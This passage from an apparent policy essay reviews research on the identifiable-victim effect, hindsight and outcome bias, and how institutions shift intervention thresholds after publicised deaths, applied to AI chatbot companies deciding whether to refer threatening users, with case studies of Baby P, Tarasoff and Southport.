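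New experiments avoid the problem of unpublished studies. Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment, and Majumder and colleagues repeated the one with the sick children. Both teams registered their plans before collecting data and used large online samples. Maier's team found an effect of about zero. Majumder's team asked 2,003 Americans how much of $5 they would give. Participants offered an average of $2.75 to a single identified child and $2.85 to a single unidentified one. For eight children, they offered an average of $2.72 when the children were identified and $2.70 when they were not.

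Neither replication copied the original exactly. The donors to Rokia had just received cash from an experimenter and could put some of it in an envelope, whereas Maier and colleagues asked people online about hypothetical gifts. Lee and Feeley's data give some support to the idea that this matters. The average correlation was statistically significant only in studies that counted actual money, where it was 0.08, though the difference between types of study could have been due to chance.

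The same objection does not apply to the study of sick children, because the original study also asked about hypothetical money. Majumder and colleagues discuss other differences from the original. They recruited American online workers rather than Israeli students, slightly distorted the photographs, and replaced an open question with a scale that stopped at $5. Many people chose the maximum, which could have hidden a difference among the most generous. The scale was still sensitive enough to detect that people offered less to children described as Russian than to children described as American.

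These replications are strong evidence against the large effects in the original experiments, but weaker evidence against a small one. Majumder and colleagues could not rule out an effect of up to 0.13 standard deviations for a single child, and the upper limit for Rokia works out at about 0.11. Lee and Feeley's average of 0.10 is just below both limits. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists no other attempts in its entries for the two originals, *Sympathy and callousness* and *The "identified victim" effect*, so a large face-to-face test with real money would still be worth running.

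Evidence is mixed even for the share of the group saved, the best-supported cause in 1997. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated experiments from that year on whether people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 or 4,500 out of 250,000. With 4,799 participants in total, the preference for the larger share did not hold in every study, and in one it reversed.

### Emotion, statistics and language models

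Recent work suggests that identifying a victim may affect people's emotions more reliably than their actions. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found that a photograph of a child produced stronger emotion but no greater willingness to donate. In one of the studies, participants who read a letter from the parents of a child with cancer were more affected than those who read a description of a hospital's work, but were willing to give less. An institution that judges public concern by how emotionally people react could therefore overestimate how much the public would sacrifice to prevent the next case.

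The finding that statistics reduce giving has more support. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026) compared videos that told one person's story, presented data, or did both. Viewers of the combined video gave 26 cents less than viewers of the story alone, after adjusting for how upset they felt. The data video reduced donations partly by making people less upset. The combined video did not significantly reduce donations in this way, so lost sympathy cannot fully explain why adding numbers to a story makes it less persuasive.

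Software does the first sorting of conversations at OpenAI, so it is somewhat relevant whether language models show the effect too. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, found that they do, with an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the effect from 0.15 to 0.41, whereas deliberation had reduced it in the Rokia experiments. Only telling the models to reason in utilitarian terms reliably removed it.

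Raiyan says the models' average is about twice the human figure for single victims, which he gives as 0.10 standard deviations. But Lee and Feeley's 0.10 was a correlation, which corresponds to about 0.20 standard deviations. On that reading, models and people were about equally biased. The step-by-step reasoning result is more useful to a company that has a model assess flagged users, because it means that asking the model to explain its reasoning is not a safe way to remove the bias.

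### From small donations to thresholds

There is little reason to expect an effect on donations measured in cents to have the same size, or even the same direction, when a reviewer decides whether to refer a user. A donor gives a few dollars of their own money once and can refuse without explanation, whereas a reviewer follows written criteria, sees many cases, and makes decisions that burden someone else. Training and routine could weaken any effect of identification, while fear of blame could strengthen it. One study that Majumder and colleagues list, by Byrd and Białek, looked beyond donations and found no strong evidence that an identified victim made people more willing to follow public health advice.

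The direction of the effect is especially uncertain for the flagged user. The donation experiments mostly used sick or hungry children, and the effect was clearest for victims who were not to blame. Someone who has typed a threat looks more like a possible offender than a blameless victim. Small and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by two of them in which people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at statistical ones, and punished them more as a result. Knowing who the user is might therefore make a reviewer quicker to call the police.

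Whether people see one case or several probably matters too. In another experiment by Kogut and Ritov, which Small and colleagues describe, people gave more to a single identified child than to a group when they saw only one of the two requests. When they saw both, they gave similar amounts to each. A committee that sets a threshold can compare likely misses and false alarms. A jury in a lawsuit over a miss hears about one attack and its victims, and the harmless users whom a lower threshold would have exposed are not in the courtroom. If identification affects legal or official decisions, it seems more likely to affect juries than committees, but none of these experiments tested either group.

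### Publicity and the other things that come with a name

The public can react strongly to a named victim even if the identifiable-victim effect is weak, because several other influences are also present when an attack becomes news. The simplest is publicity, which increases the number of people who respond even if it doesn't change how strongly each person feels. If ten million people had heard about Jessica McClure, the $700,000 donated to her would have averaged seven cents per person. A company that receives 50,000 angry messages after an attack learns that many people know about it, but not that each of them would accept a much lower threshold.

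Vividness had little effect in the 1997 experiments, but a few lines about a secretary are far less vivid than a week of television coverage. Jenni and Loewenstein thought a sufficiently compelling victim could produce the effect that theirs did not. Certainty also changes, because the company is weighing a small probability of harm before an attack, and afterwards everyone knows that people died. Someone who would have accepted the risk could reasonably be horrified by the result without caring more about identified people than about statistical ones.

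The share of the group harmed depends partly on how people define the group. The same miss can be described as one attacker among 100 million users, one of the 10 users who would have attacked someone, or half the children in a classroom. Jenni and Loewenstein doubt that policy should generally depend on the choice of reference group, since any hazard has reference groups of almost any size. Stating the number of deaths and using the same denominator for misses and false alarms would help an institution review its threshold.

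Each of these influences calls for a different correction. If publicity drives the pressure to change a threshold, the institution should check whether similar misses that received no coverage led to the same demands. If vividness drives it, the institution could give reviewers equally detailed accounts of users harmed by false alarms. Neither step would do much about blame, which the donation experiments did not measure. A donor decides whether to help someone still in need, but the people identified by an institution's miss are already dead.

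## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of a past decision

People who judge a miss already know that someone was hurt, which the institution did not know when it decided. Decades of research suggest that people find such knowledge hard to set aside. It can make the harm seem more foreseeable than it would have seemed beforehand, which is called hindsight bias. It can also lead people to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even though the decider would have had the same information had it turned out well. This is called outcome bias.

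After a chatbot user commits an attack, someone with hindsight bias thinks the company should have predicted the attack. Someone with outcome bias might accept that the user looked no more dangerous than thousands of others, but still think the decision to leave that user alone was worse because people died.

### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. Baron and Hershey (1988) describe his method in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. People read about a situation that could have ended in several ways and estimated the probability of each ending. Fischhoff told some of them how it had ended, then asked them to answer as readers who didn't know the ending would. They rated the ending they had been told as more probable than uninformed readers did.

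Fischhoff also asked people how relevant each detail in the description was, and their answers depended on which ending they had heard. This suggests that people look for an explanation of what happened, and that details that fit the explanation come to seem important while the others fade. Roese and Vohs (2012), in their review *Hindsight Bias*, call this sensemaking and report that a better story produces a larger bias. In one study they describe, people read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it had ended in rape. A week later, those readers misremembered details in ways that fitted the rape.

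A man who asks a chatbot how quickly police could reach a shopping centre may be writing a novel. If he later attacks the centre, the same question looks like reconnaissance, and it is hard to remember that it once had other plausible explanations.

The bias weakens when people have no such story to tell. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, a Columbia Law Review essay on how courts should treat outcomes, the bias does not appear when unforeseeable chance caused the outcome, or when people can easily calculate how likely the outcome was beforehand. Neither exception applies to threatening conversations, because the attacker's messages provide a story and nobody can calculate the odds.

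Researchers have found hindsight bias many times. Some ask the same people for estimates before and after an event, while others, like Fischhoff, compare people who know the outcome with people who do not. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found it with both methods in one experiment. One exception is *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, in which participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, although their memories of what they had expected shifted towards what had happened.

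Hindsight bias has a modest effect on average. *Hindsight Evidence* cites a 1991 analysis of 122 studies, which estimated that it would change the decisions of at most 7 to 27 per cent of people judging an unfamiliar matter. An effect of this size could reverse a close jury vote but would seldom reverse a lopsided one.

### Outcome bias

Anyone who overestimates how foreseeable a death was will think worse of whoever failed to prevent it. Baron and Hershey tested whether a bad result affects ratings of a decision even when people know the exact odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. Students rated his doctor's decision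 to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should affect ratings of decisions. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

People might suspect that a doctor knew more than the description revealed, so another experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated taking the $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

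Baron and Hershey suggest that people learn to judge decisions by their results because this works well when they know little else, and keep doing so even when they know everything relevant. A bad result may also draw attention to the arguments against a decision, as when a patient's death makes the risks of surgery more noticeable. When they asked people how important various arguments were, the outcome changed the answers for some kinds of decision but not for others, so this shift in attention can be only part of the explanation.

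Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, so nobody could repeat a rating they had given to another version. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death, both on the "correct" side of the scale. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations when the doctor had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had.

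These participants differed sharply from the original students on whether outcomes should count. Only 44 of 705 said outcomes definitely or probably should not count, and even those 44 rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. Some people may have thought the question was about the operation's possible results. But if the answers mean what they seem to, most people who judge decisions by their outcomes are following their own standard, which differs from the one jurors must apply under negligence law.

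The severity of the outcome can also affect how people judge a decision. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, describes a study in which anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases that had gone wrong. They judged the care appropriate 31 per cent less often when they believed the injury was permanent rather than temporary.

### The city, the bridge and the flood

Both biases can operate in a lawsuit. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much these biases might affect a negligence case, in which a court must judge the defendant by what the defendant knew before the accident. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates each listened to a half-hour recording with slides about the city of Duluth, which had built a drawbridge and employed an operator during the shipping season. The question was whether to keep an operator there in winter, when the river usually froze.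 If ice or debris jammed under the bridge, the river could flood, and an operator could prevent this by raising the bridge.

Six witnesses testified. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. The current dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters. A retired inspector claimed that boats had broken loose four or five times in his 40 years of service, but could not recall the occasions.

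An operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so participants had to favour the operator if they thought the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent. This threshold follows from a formula by the American judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Like the rule for referrals, the formula turns a comparison of costs into a threshold. Participants heard both costs in the recording, so they only had to estimate the probability.

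There were three versions:

- **Foresight:** Participants sat on a planning committee that had not yet made the decision.
- **Hindsight:** Participants were jurors. The city had decided against an operator, a barge and chunks of ice had jammed under the bridge in its first winter, and the flood had damaged a bakery, whose owner was suing.
- **Hindsight with a warning:** Participants heard the same trial, but the judge asked them at the start to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end the judge reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and told them to think of all the ways the flood might not have happened. The defence lawyer also asked them to imagine an operator sitting in a booth all winter for nothing.

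In foresight, 6 of 25 participants (24 per cent) wanted the operator. In hindsight, 15 of 26 (58 per cent) held the city liable for not having one, as did 14 of the 25 (56 per cent) who received the warning. Across the two trial versions, 57 per cent of jurors held the city liable for a decision that about three-quarters of the committee members had also made.

Hindsight probably had an effect, but the groups were small and the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 11 to 54 percentage points. The result for the warning is weaker still, because an experiment of this size could have missed a benefit of 20 points. The participants also decided alone, without a jury's deliberation, and heard nothing about the burden of proof. People may be more inclined to assign blame in a trial than in a planning meeting. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that real defendants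 face the same change of setting, so they would be at the same disadvantage whatever its cause.

It is also unclear how the jurors reached their verdicts. They gave higher probabilities than the committee members overall, as hindsight bias predicts. But people who reached the same decision gave similar probabilities whether they judged in foresight or in hindsight. Some jurors may have decided who should win and then picked a probability on the appropriate side of 10 per cent.

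The experiment also does not show whose estimates were closer to the truth. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate disasters that have not happened yet. Even so, the jury would hold the city to a standard that most people did not apply when making the decision themselves.

### Therapists and violent patients

An experiment by Susan and Gary LaBine, published in 1996, more closely resembles the situation of a company that reads a threat. The study was prompted by concern over the Tarasoff ruling, which dealt with a therapist's duty when a patient threatens someone. According to Peters, participants read about a therapist who had taken some precautions with a potentially violent patient, such as alerting the police. Some were told that the patient later became violent, some were told that he did not, and the rest were told nothing about what happened.

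*Hindsight Evidence* reports that 24 per cent of those who knew of the violence found the therapist negligent, compared with 9 per cent of those who did not know the outcome and 6 per cent of those who knew there had been no violence. Those who knew of the violence also rated it more foreseeable.

In one experiment, three-quarters of the people who knew that violence had occurred still did not find the therapist negligent. Hindsight seems to change the most verdicts when opinion is already divided. In another experiment, a third of lay participants judging beforehand thought a railway should stop running trains on a hazardous stretch of track, and two-thirds of those judging after an accident called the railway reckless.

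The LaBines suspected that hindsight had influenced a real case, *Davis v. Lhim*. A patient had shot his mother dead when she tried to stop him firing a shotgun. The only evidence that he had threatened her was an emergency room note, written two years earlier, that he "keeps threatening his mother for money". A Michigan court concluded that she was a foreseeable victim of his psychiatrist's negligence. If a chatbot company stores years of a user's conversations, anyone reviewing them after an attack will have many more such remarks to choose from.

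### Professional judges

Results for judges are less consistent than those for lay people. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan on 84 German judges with one to eight years of trial experience. Judges who knew the outcome of a criminal negligence case thought the harm more foreseeable, and so found negligence more often.

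American studies of judges have produced mixed results. *Hindsight Evidence* reports that federal magistrate judges who learned how an appeal had ended overestimated how likely they would have been to predict it. But when judges considered the railway case, 25 per cent found against the company in hindsight and 15 per cent in foresight, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a study of 900 state and federal judges, knowing what a police search had found made no difference to whether they thought the police had sufficient grounds for it. Judges often rule on searches that uncovered something, so they may have learned to discount the result, but this is a guess.

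Hindsight can also make false alarms look worse. In another study, administrative law judges were more likely to say that a shop had wrongly detained a Black teenager because of his race when he turned out to have stolen nothing. The false alarm was obvious in that case, but false alarms are seldom obvious after a referral, so hindsight will usually make a company's misses look worse without doing the same to its false alarms.

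### When an outcome is real evidence

People should sometimes consider the outcome when judging a past decision. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, so a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. In its example, 25 of 100 good decisions turn out badly, as do 75 of 100 bad ones. Someone who knows only that one of these decisions turned out badly should raise the probability that it was bad from 50 to 75 per cent.

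Baron and Hershey accept this reasoning, so they gave participants all the relevant information the doctor had. An outcome helps in judging a decision only if it reveals something new about the risk or about what the decider knew. *Hindsight Evidence* gives the example of a father who bets half his children's money on black at roulette. His chance of losing was 52.6 per cent, and the bet was equally imprudent whether he won or lost.

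In *Sherrod v. Berry*, American appeal judges disagreed about whether a jury should have heard that a driver shot by a police officer was unarmed. The officer said the driver had moved his hand quickly into his coat as if to reach for a weapon. Most of the judges held that the jury should not have heard the evidence, because the officer did not know the driver was unarmed when he fired. The dissenters thought it could help the jury decide what sort of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer.

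The dissenters have the better argument when much depends on the decider's own account. But a chatbot company usually has a record of the conversation, so a court can read exactly what the user wrote, and the attack does not change that record.

An outcome can also improve an estimate of risk without showing that the earlier estimate was careless. Suppose Duluth's planners had thought that the yearly chance of a flood was either 5 or 15 per cent, each equally likely. Their average estimate would have been 10 per cent, exactly at the threshold. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely under the higher figure, so it would raise the average to 12.5 per cent. The city should then hire an operator for the next winter, but this does not mean that it should have hired one for the last. Roese and Vohs similarly distinguish using new knowledge to guide future plans from using it to judge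 people who could not have had it.

### What a single miss shows about a threshold

Suppose people disagree about whether a company's threshold is lax, so high that it allows an average of 4 misses a year, or strict, low enough to allow an average of 2. If misses occur independently, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻⁴, or 98 per cent, with the lax threshold and 1 − e⁻², or 86 per cent, with the strict one. Learning that at least one miss occurred therefore favours "lax" by a factor of about 1.14. Someone who thought the two equally likely should now put the probability of "lax" at 53 per cent.

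A full count of the year's misses can be much more informative. A count of k misses favours "lax" by a factor of 2ᵏ × e⁻².

| What people learn about the year | Factor in favour of "lax" | Probability of "lax", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one miss | 1.14 | 53% |
| Exactly 1 miss | 0.27 | 21% |
| Exactly 3 misses | 1.08 | 52% |
| Exactly 6 misses | 8.7 | 90% |

A year with exactly one miss is evidence that the threshold was strict, because a lax one would usually have produced more. So when people hear of one terrible case and conclude that the threshold was lax, the opposite may be true. To find out, they would need to know whether there were other misses that the news didn't report.

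The factor of 1.14 is small because even the strict threshold will probably produce a miss within the year. If a good threshold would allow only one miss in ten years and a bad one would still allow 4 a year, a miss in any given year would be about 10 times as likely under the bad threshold. A miss is also more informative at a small company. If the lax threshold led to 4 misses a century and the strict one to 2, a miss this year would be almost twice as likely under the lax threshold. If attackers imitate one another, misses are not independent, and a high count is weaker evidence than it appears to be in the table.

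Even proof that the threshold was lax would not show that it was wrong, because the strict one might add too many false alarms. The number of victims is also weak evidence that the threshold was wrong. *Hindsight Evidence* points out that a larger loss often suggests worse conduct, as when a supposedly safe investment loses 99 per cent of its value instead of 2 per cent. But the number of people an attacker kills depends mainly on factors such as the weapon, the place and the speed of the police, which have little to do with the company's threshold.

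A miss is more useful as a reason to look for better evidence than as evidence itself. Investigators might find a reviewer's note, written before the attack, that the user had named a school and a date and said he owned a gun. Suppose such notes would turn up after 40 per cent of misses at a company that applied its threshold carelessly and 4 per cent at one that applied it well. Finding one would be 10 times as likely if the company had been careless, so it would raise a 50 per cent probability of carelessness to 91 per cent.

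Reviewers' notes in an attacker's file are weaker evidence if reviewers often wrote similar notes about users who harmed nobody. Investigators who open only the attacker's file cannot find out how often that happened. Roese and Vohs describe a manager who hires someone with good credentials and has to dismiss them a year later. Senior management reviews the hiring decision and finds several "warning signs", but the files of successful employees might contain the same ones.

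### Which remedies work

Kamin and Rachlinski review earlier experiments in which researchers tried to counter hindsight bias by telling people about it, urging them to try harder or rewarding them for unbiased answers. None of these methods worked. Oeberst and Goeckenjan's explanation is that hindsight bias comes from effortful reasoning about causes, so thinking harder in the same way does not remove it.

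Considering the opposite, which means working out how the same facts could have led to a different result, works better. *Hindsight Evidence* describes a study in which mock jurors judged an auditor who had called a company stable six months before it failed. They judged the auditor more favourably after estimating the probability of two events that would have kept the company solvent. Most studies find that the technique markedly reduces hindsight bias, but none has found that it reliably eliminates it.

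The most successful versions of the technique had people write down alternative outcomes or estimate their probability, whereas Duluth's judge only asked jurors to think about them. Asking for too many alternatives can increase the bias, perhaps because people who struggle to think of them decide that the outcome was inevitable. No study has tested the technique on judges deciding criminal negligence cases.

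Lawyers may be able to supply the alternatives. In an experiment by Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington, a defence lawyer told mock jurors that the plaintiff wanted to turn them into "Monday-morning quarterbacks" and urged them to focus on the time before the outcome. This removed most of the effect of hindsight. In the railway experiment, participants who acted as jurors and heard closing arguments were less affected by hindsight than those who gave their opinion as citizens.

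Another way to reduce the bias is to split a trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant is liable before they hear about the damage. In one federal court district in Illinois, defendants won about a third of ordinary trials and more than half of split ones, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. Defendants also won more often in split trials in a mock trial experiment, but Peters notes that the plaintiffs who won those trials received larger awards.

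| Remedy | Against the defendant in foresight | In hindsight, without the remedy | In hindsight, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's warning (Duluth) | 24% | 58% | 56% |
| Defence lawyer's closing argument | 29% | 57% | 37% |
| Acting as a juror and hearing arguments (railway) | 33% | 74% | 59% |
| Splitting the trial | Not measured | 85% | 69% |

A fall in verdicts against defendants does not prove that jurors have become less biased. In another study of auditors, telling mock jurors to avoid hindsight bias had little effect. Telling them that a negligent auditor could face a severe fine or expulsion from the profession brought their ratings back to the level given by people who did not know the outcome. They may have judged the risk more accurately, or they may have been reluctant to ruin the auditor's career.

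Withholding the outcome is the surest remedy, because people cannot be influenced by something they do not know. It is also the hardest to use in court. Even jurors in a split trial know that somebody is suing over an injury, and a German judge cannot decide a criminal negligence case without knowing what harm occurred. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving expert witnesses only the information that the defendant had, but experts would already know the outcome of a famous case, and they could guess it if they received only cases that had ended badly. In a case like *Sherrod*, withholding the outcome would also hide real evidence.

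Courts can also change the legal standard instead of trying to change how jurors think. American courts generally refuse to review company directors' business decisions unless the directors acted in bad faith. Rachlinski has proposed that following an industry's customary precautions should count as reasonable care where those precautions are reliable.

Peters warns against rushing into reforms that favour defendants. Real jurors deliberate, know that their verdict matters and are often suspicious of plaintiffs' motives, so hindsight may do less damage in court than in experiments. For referrals, a court that treated common practice among AI companies as reasonable care would protect the companies from hindsight but let them choose their own cost ratio.

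## How institutions move their thresholds after a publicised death

A lawsuit over a miss can take years. Institutions often change their thresholds long before the verdict because newspapers, ministers and their own managers react within days of a death becoming public.

### The feedback loop

The change can happen in steps that reinforce one another:

1. An institution does not act, and someone dies. Reporters publish the victim's name and photograph, and an inquiry looks for people who could have prevented the death.
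2. Staff see colleagues lose their jobs or reputations. They and their managers start to act on weaker evidence.
3. More harmless people come under suspicion. Some complain, but each complaint concerns one family or one user, and few people outside the institution hear about it.
4. Nobody counts the extra false alarms, so there is little pressure to raise the threshold again. The next publicised death lowers it further.

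Mansell's *The Underlying Instability in Statutory Child Protection* describes this pattern in New Zealand, where growing attention to children's deaths led the authorities to screen more families for risk. Munro, in *Response to "Stabilisation of the Statutory Child Protection Response"*, finds the analysis persuasive but is less hopeful about fixing the problem, because the political pressures that move the threshold would also act on anyone who tried to keep it stable.

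The loop can arise even when everyone acts rationally. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is about 0.1 per cent, assuming that acting always prevents the harm. But an employee might expect a miss to end their career and a complaint about a false alarm to take up only an afternoon. If that makes a miss 10,000 times as bad for the employee, the safest threshold for them is 0.01 per cent. A scandal raises the employee's ratio by making blame more likely, even if it reveals nothing new about the risk.

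A growing workload eventually limits the loop, but it also leaves employees less time for each case, so they gather worse evidence and may make more errors of both kinds.

### When the old threshold was wrong

A scandal can also correct a threshold that had been too high for years. Neglected children cannot vote, hire lawyers or write to newspapers, and most of them suffer without dying, so failures to help them also go uncounted. On this view, a publicised death gives politicians a reason to direct money and attention to people they had been ignoring, and the institution should have acted on the extra cases that follow all along.

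Both accounts predict more interventions after a publicised death, so a rise alone cannot show which is right. It also proves little that the added cases are weaker than the old ones, because lowering any threshold has that effect. More useful evidence would be whether:

- people outside the institution who examine the added cases think it should have acted
- records from before the scandal show that it was acting too late
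- equally serious misses that received no publicity led to the same change
- the threshold drifts back up as coverage fades
- anyone estimated both kinds of error before choosing the new threshold

Both accounts can be true of one scandal, which might push a threshold in the right direction but too far. Staff may also miss a case because they misapplied a sound threshold, and then lowering it for everyone is the wrong remedy.

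### Care applications after Baby P

Peter Connelly, whom newspapers first called Baby P, died in London in August 2007 at 17 months old. He had suffered months of abuse while social workers, doctors and police were in contact with his family. National media first reported the case on 11 November 2008. The government commissioned an urgent review of child protection and forced out the head of children's services in Haringey, the borough responsible. The Court of Appeal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

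English councils can ask a family court for a care order, which lets them decide where a child lives. They must show that the child is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm because of poor care at home, or is beyond parental control. *The Impact of the Baby Peter Case on Applications for Care Orders* (Macleod, Hart and colleagues, 2010) gives the number of applications in each quarter, including those for the milder supervision orders.

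| Quarter | 2007–08 | 2008–09 | 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | 1,582 | 1,148 | 2,087 |
| July–September | 1,630 | 1,457 | 2,171 |
| October–December | 1,471 | 1,800 | 2,185 |
| January–March | 1,552 | 2,069 | – |

Applications in October to December rose by 49 per cent between 2007 and 2009. But the rise began before the publicity, after a sharp dip in spring 2008. That April, a new court procedure required councils to do more preparation, and councils also became responsible for court fees of up to £4,825 per case. London boroughs, which had already tried the procedure, had no dip.

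Councils had probably postponed some of the later applications. Between April and September 2008, they made about 510 fewer applications than they would have at the average rate for 2007–08. Between October 2008 and December 2009, they made about 2,520 more than at that rate. Even if every postponed case eventually reached court, postponement would explain only about a fifth of the excess.

The dip also exaggerated the rise in some comparisons. The Independent's *Children in care numbers soar* (2009) reported that applications had more than doubled, from 368 in June 2008 to 784 in June 2009, but June 2008 was in the middle of the dip.

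The increase in care applications lasted. *Three weeks in November... three years on* (Guy, Blessington and Green, 2012) counted 10,218 applications in the year to March 2012, 62 per cent more than in 2007–08. A brief panic would not explain this. A recession, more births and better detection of neglect may have contributed, but 48 per cent of the written answers about why applications kept rising mentioned the Baby P case.

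Guy and colleagues worked for Cafcass, the agency that represents children in English family courts. They asked its guardians, experienced social workers whom courts appoint for each child, whether councils had applied at the right time. Cafcass had already asked guardians the same question about cases from the three weeks after the story broke.

| Guardians' view of the timing | Cases from November 2008 | Cases from November 2011 |
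|---|---|---|
| Too early | 2% | 4% |
| Right | 54% | 67% |
| Too late | 44% | 29% |

Guardians thought that councils had often waited too long to go to court, especially in cases of neglect. In 85 per cent of the 2011 cases, they saw no other course that the council should have taken first. They would probably have called many more cases premature if fear had led councils to bring many weak ones. The later survey is more reliable because 203 of 246 eligible guardians answered it, compared with 55 of 269 for the earlier one.

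Guardians are not fully independent judges of the threshold, since they belong to the same profession and read the same headlines. In a survey by Macleod and colleagues, 25 of the 37 councils that answered said courts were approving the same share of applications as before. This is some evidence that most of the added applications were justified, although judges might have become more cautious too, and 115 councils did not answer.

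The evidence is less favourable at earlier stages. One team leader told Macleod and colleagues that reports of concern about children rose from about 130 a month to 160 in November and December 2008, then fell to between 120 and 130. Another interviewee said more than half of the reports just after the publicity were too weak to justify even an initial assessment. This looks like the loop, although the first team's surge lasted only two months.

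Investigations kept increasing for years. In *Adoption and child protection trends for children aged under five in England*, Bilson and Munro compared children who turned five in 2011–12 with those who turned five in 2016–17. The number investigated before their fifth birthday rose by 35 per cent, to one child in 16, and the number who went through an unfounded investigation rose faster, by 60 per cent. The older children were still toddlers when the Baby P case became public, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison.

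Councils still seem to have kept their most intrusive measures for serious cases. *In-home support or out of home care?* found that the vast majority of children on formal protection plans or placed away from home had suffered several types of maltreatment, at least one of them severe. There is therefore a strong case that the rise in court applications was an overdue correction. The loop better explains the short-lived surge in weak reports and perhaps some of the growth in investigations.

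### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, decided he was rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her that October.

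Her parents sued. In 1974 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists could have a duty to warn a patient's intended victim. It reheard the case and in 1976 replaced this with a broader duty to protect. The duty applies when a therapist decides that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have done so by professional standards. The therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them, telling the police or taking other steps. Plaintiffs have since tried to apply this duty to an AI company.

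The psychologist in this case reported the threat to the police, but they released Poddar. The problem was therefore q, the chance that a report prevents an attack. Making therapists call the police on weaker evidence would not have saved Tarasoff, but a warning might have.

The ruling may also have been an overdue correction. Tarasoff was not a patient, did not know about the threat and had no say in the confidentiality rule that put her at risk. Before the ruling, therapists had clear duties to their patients but hardly any to the people those patients threatened. William Clark, one of the dissenting judges, objected that the new duty would lead to more deaths, because patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts.

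Edwards (2014) tested this prediction. American states adopted different duties at different times, so Edwards could compare how the homicide rate changed in states that adopted a mandatory duty to warn and in states that did not over the same years. A fixed-effects model removed lasting differences between states and changes that affected every state equally. Edwards estimated that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5 per cent. If the rate is per 100,000 people, as is usual, that is about 40 more killings a year in a state of ten million.

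If Edwards is right, a duty meant to prevent misses caused more of them. The decision rule for referrals assumes that people will keep disclosing the same things whatever the threshold. If a lower threshold makes dangerous people stop talking, the institution loses its evidence and perhaps its chance to help them.

There are several reasons to doubt the size of the estimate:

- **Plausibility:** Only some killers are ever likely to see a therapist, and only some of those would change what they say because of a law that many patients have never heard of. It is hard to see how this could account for one killing in 21.
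- **Other causes:** Homicide rates rose and fell sharply while states were adopting these laws, and at different times in different places. The method cannot remove a local change that happened to coincide with a new law. An early draft controlled for the spread of crack cocaine, but gangs, policing and other laws changed as well.
- **Classification:** Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty, while Herbert and colleagues counted 27 in 2002. They disagreed about whether some court decisions had created one.
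- **Sensitivity:** A 2010 draft put the effect at 9.5 per cent, almost twice the published figure.
- **Missing steps:** State homicide rates do not show whether patients left treatment, whether therapists turned them away or whether any of the additional killers had been patients.

Econometricians have also shown since 2014 that this method can give misleading estimates when places adopt a law at different times and its effects grow or fade, because it uses early adopters as a comparison group for later ones. Clark's prediction is still plausible, and the study is some evidence for it, but 5 per cent is a poor guide to what another institution should expect.

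Therapists may also fear the duty more than their legal risk warrants. Of 70 Tarasoff-related appeals between 1985 and 2006, only 6 involved verdicts for the plaintiff. Legislatures have since made the duty more definite. According to *No duty to warn in California* (2014), a law that took effect in 2013 clarified that California therapists have a duty to protect but are not required to warn. A therapist who warns both the potential victim and the police is immune from liability. If a therapist thinks a warning would make the patient more dangerous, they can choose another response and are liable only if that response was negligent.

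This gives therapists more certainty but also an incentive to warn even when something else might work better. Warning is the legally safest choice, and a needless warning carries little legal risk.

### Prevent after the Southport attack

On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, then 17, killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and injured ten other people. Prevent, the British government's programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists, had already received three reports, known as referrals, about him. Teachers, doctors and police officers can all make referrals. Police assess each one and can pass it to a local panel, which may offer mentoring or other support through the Channel scheme.

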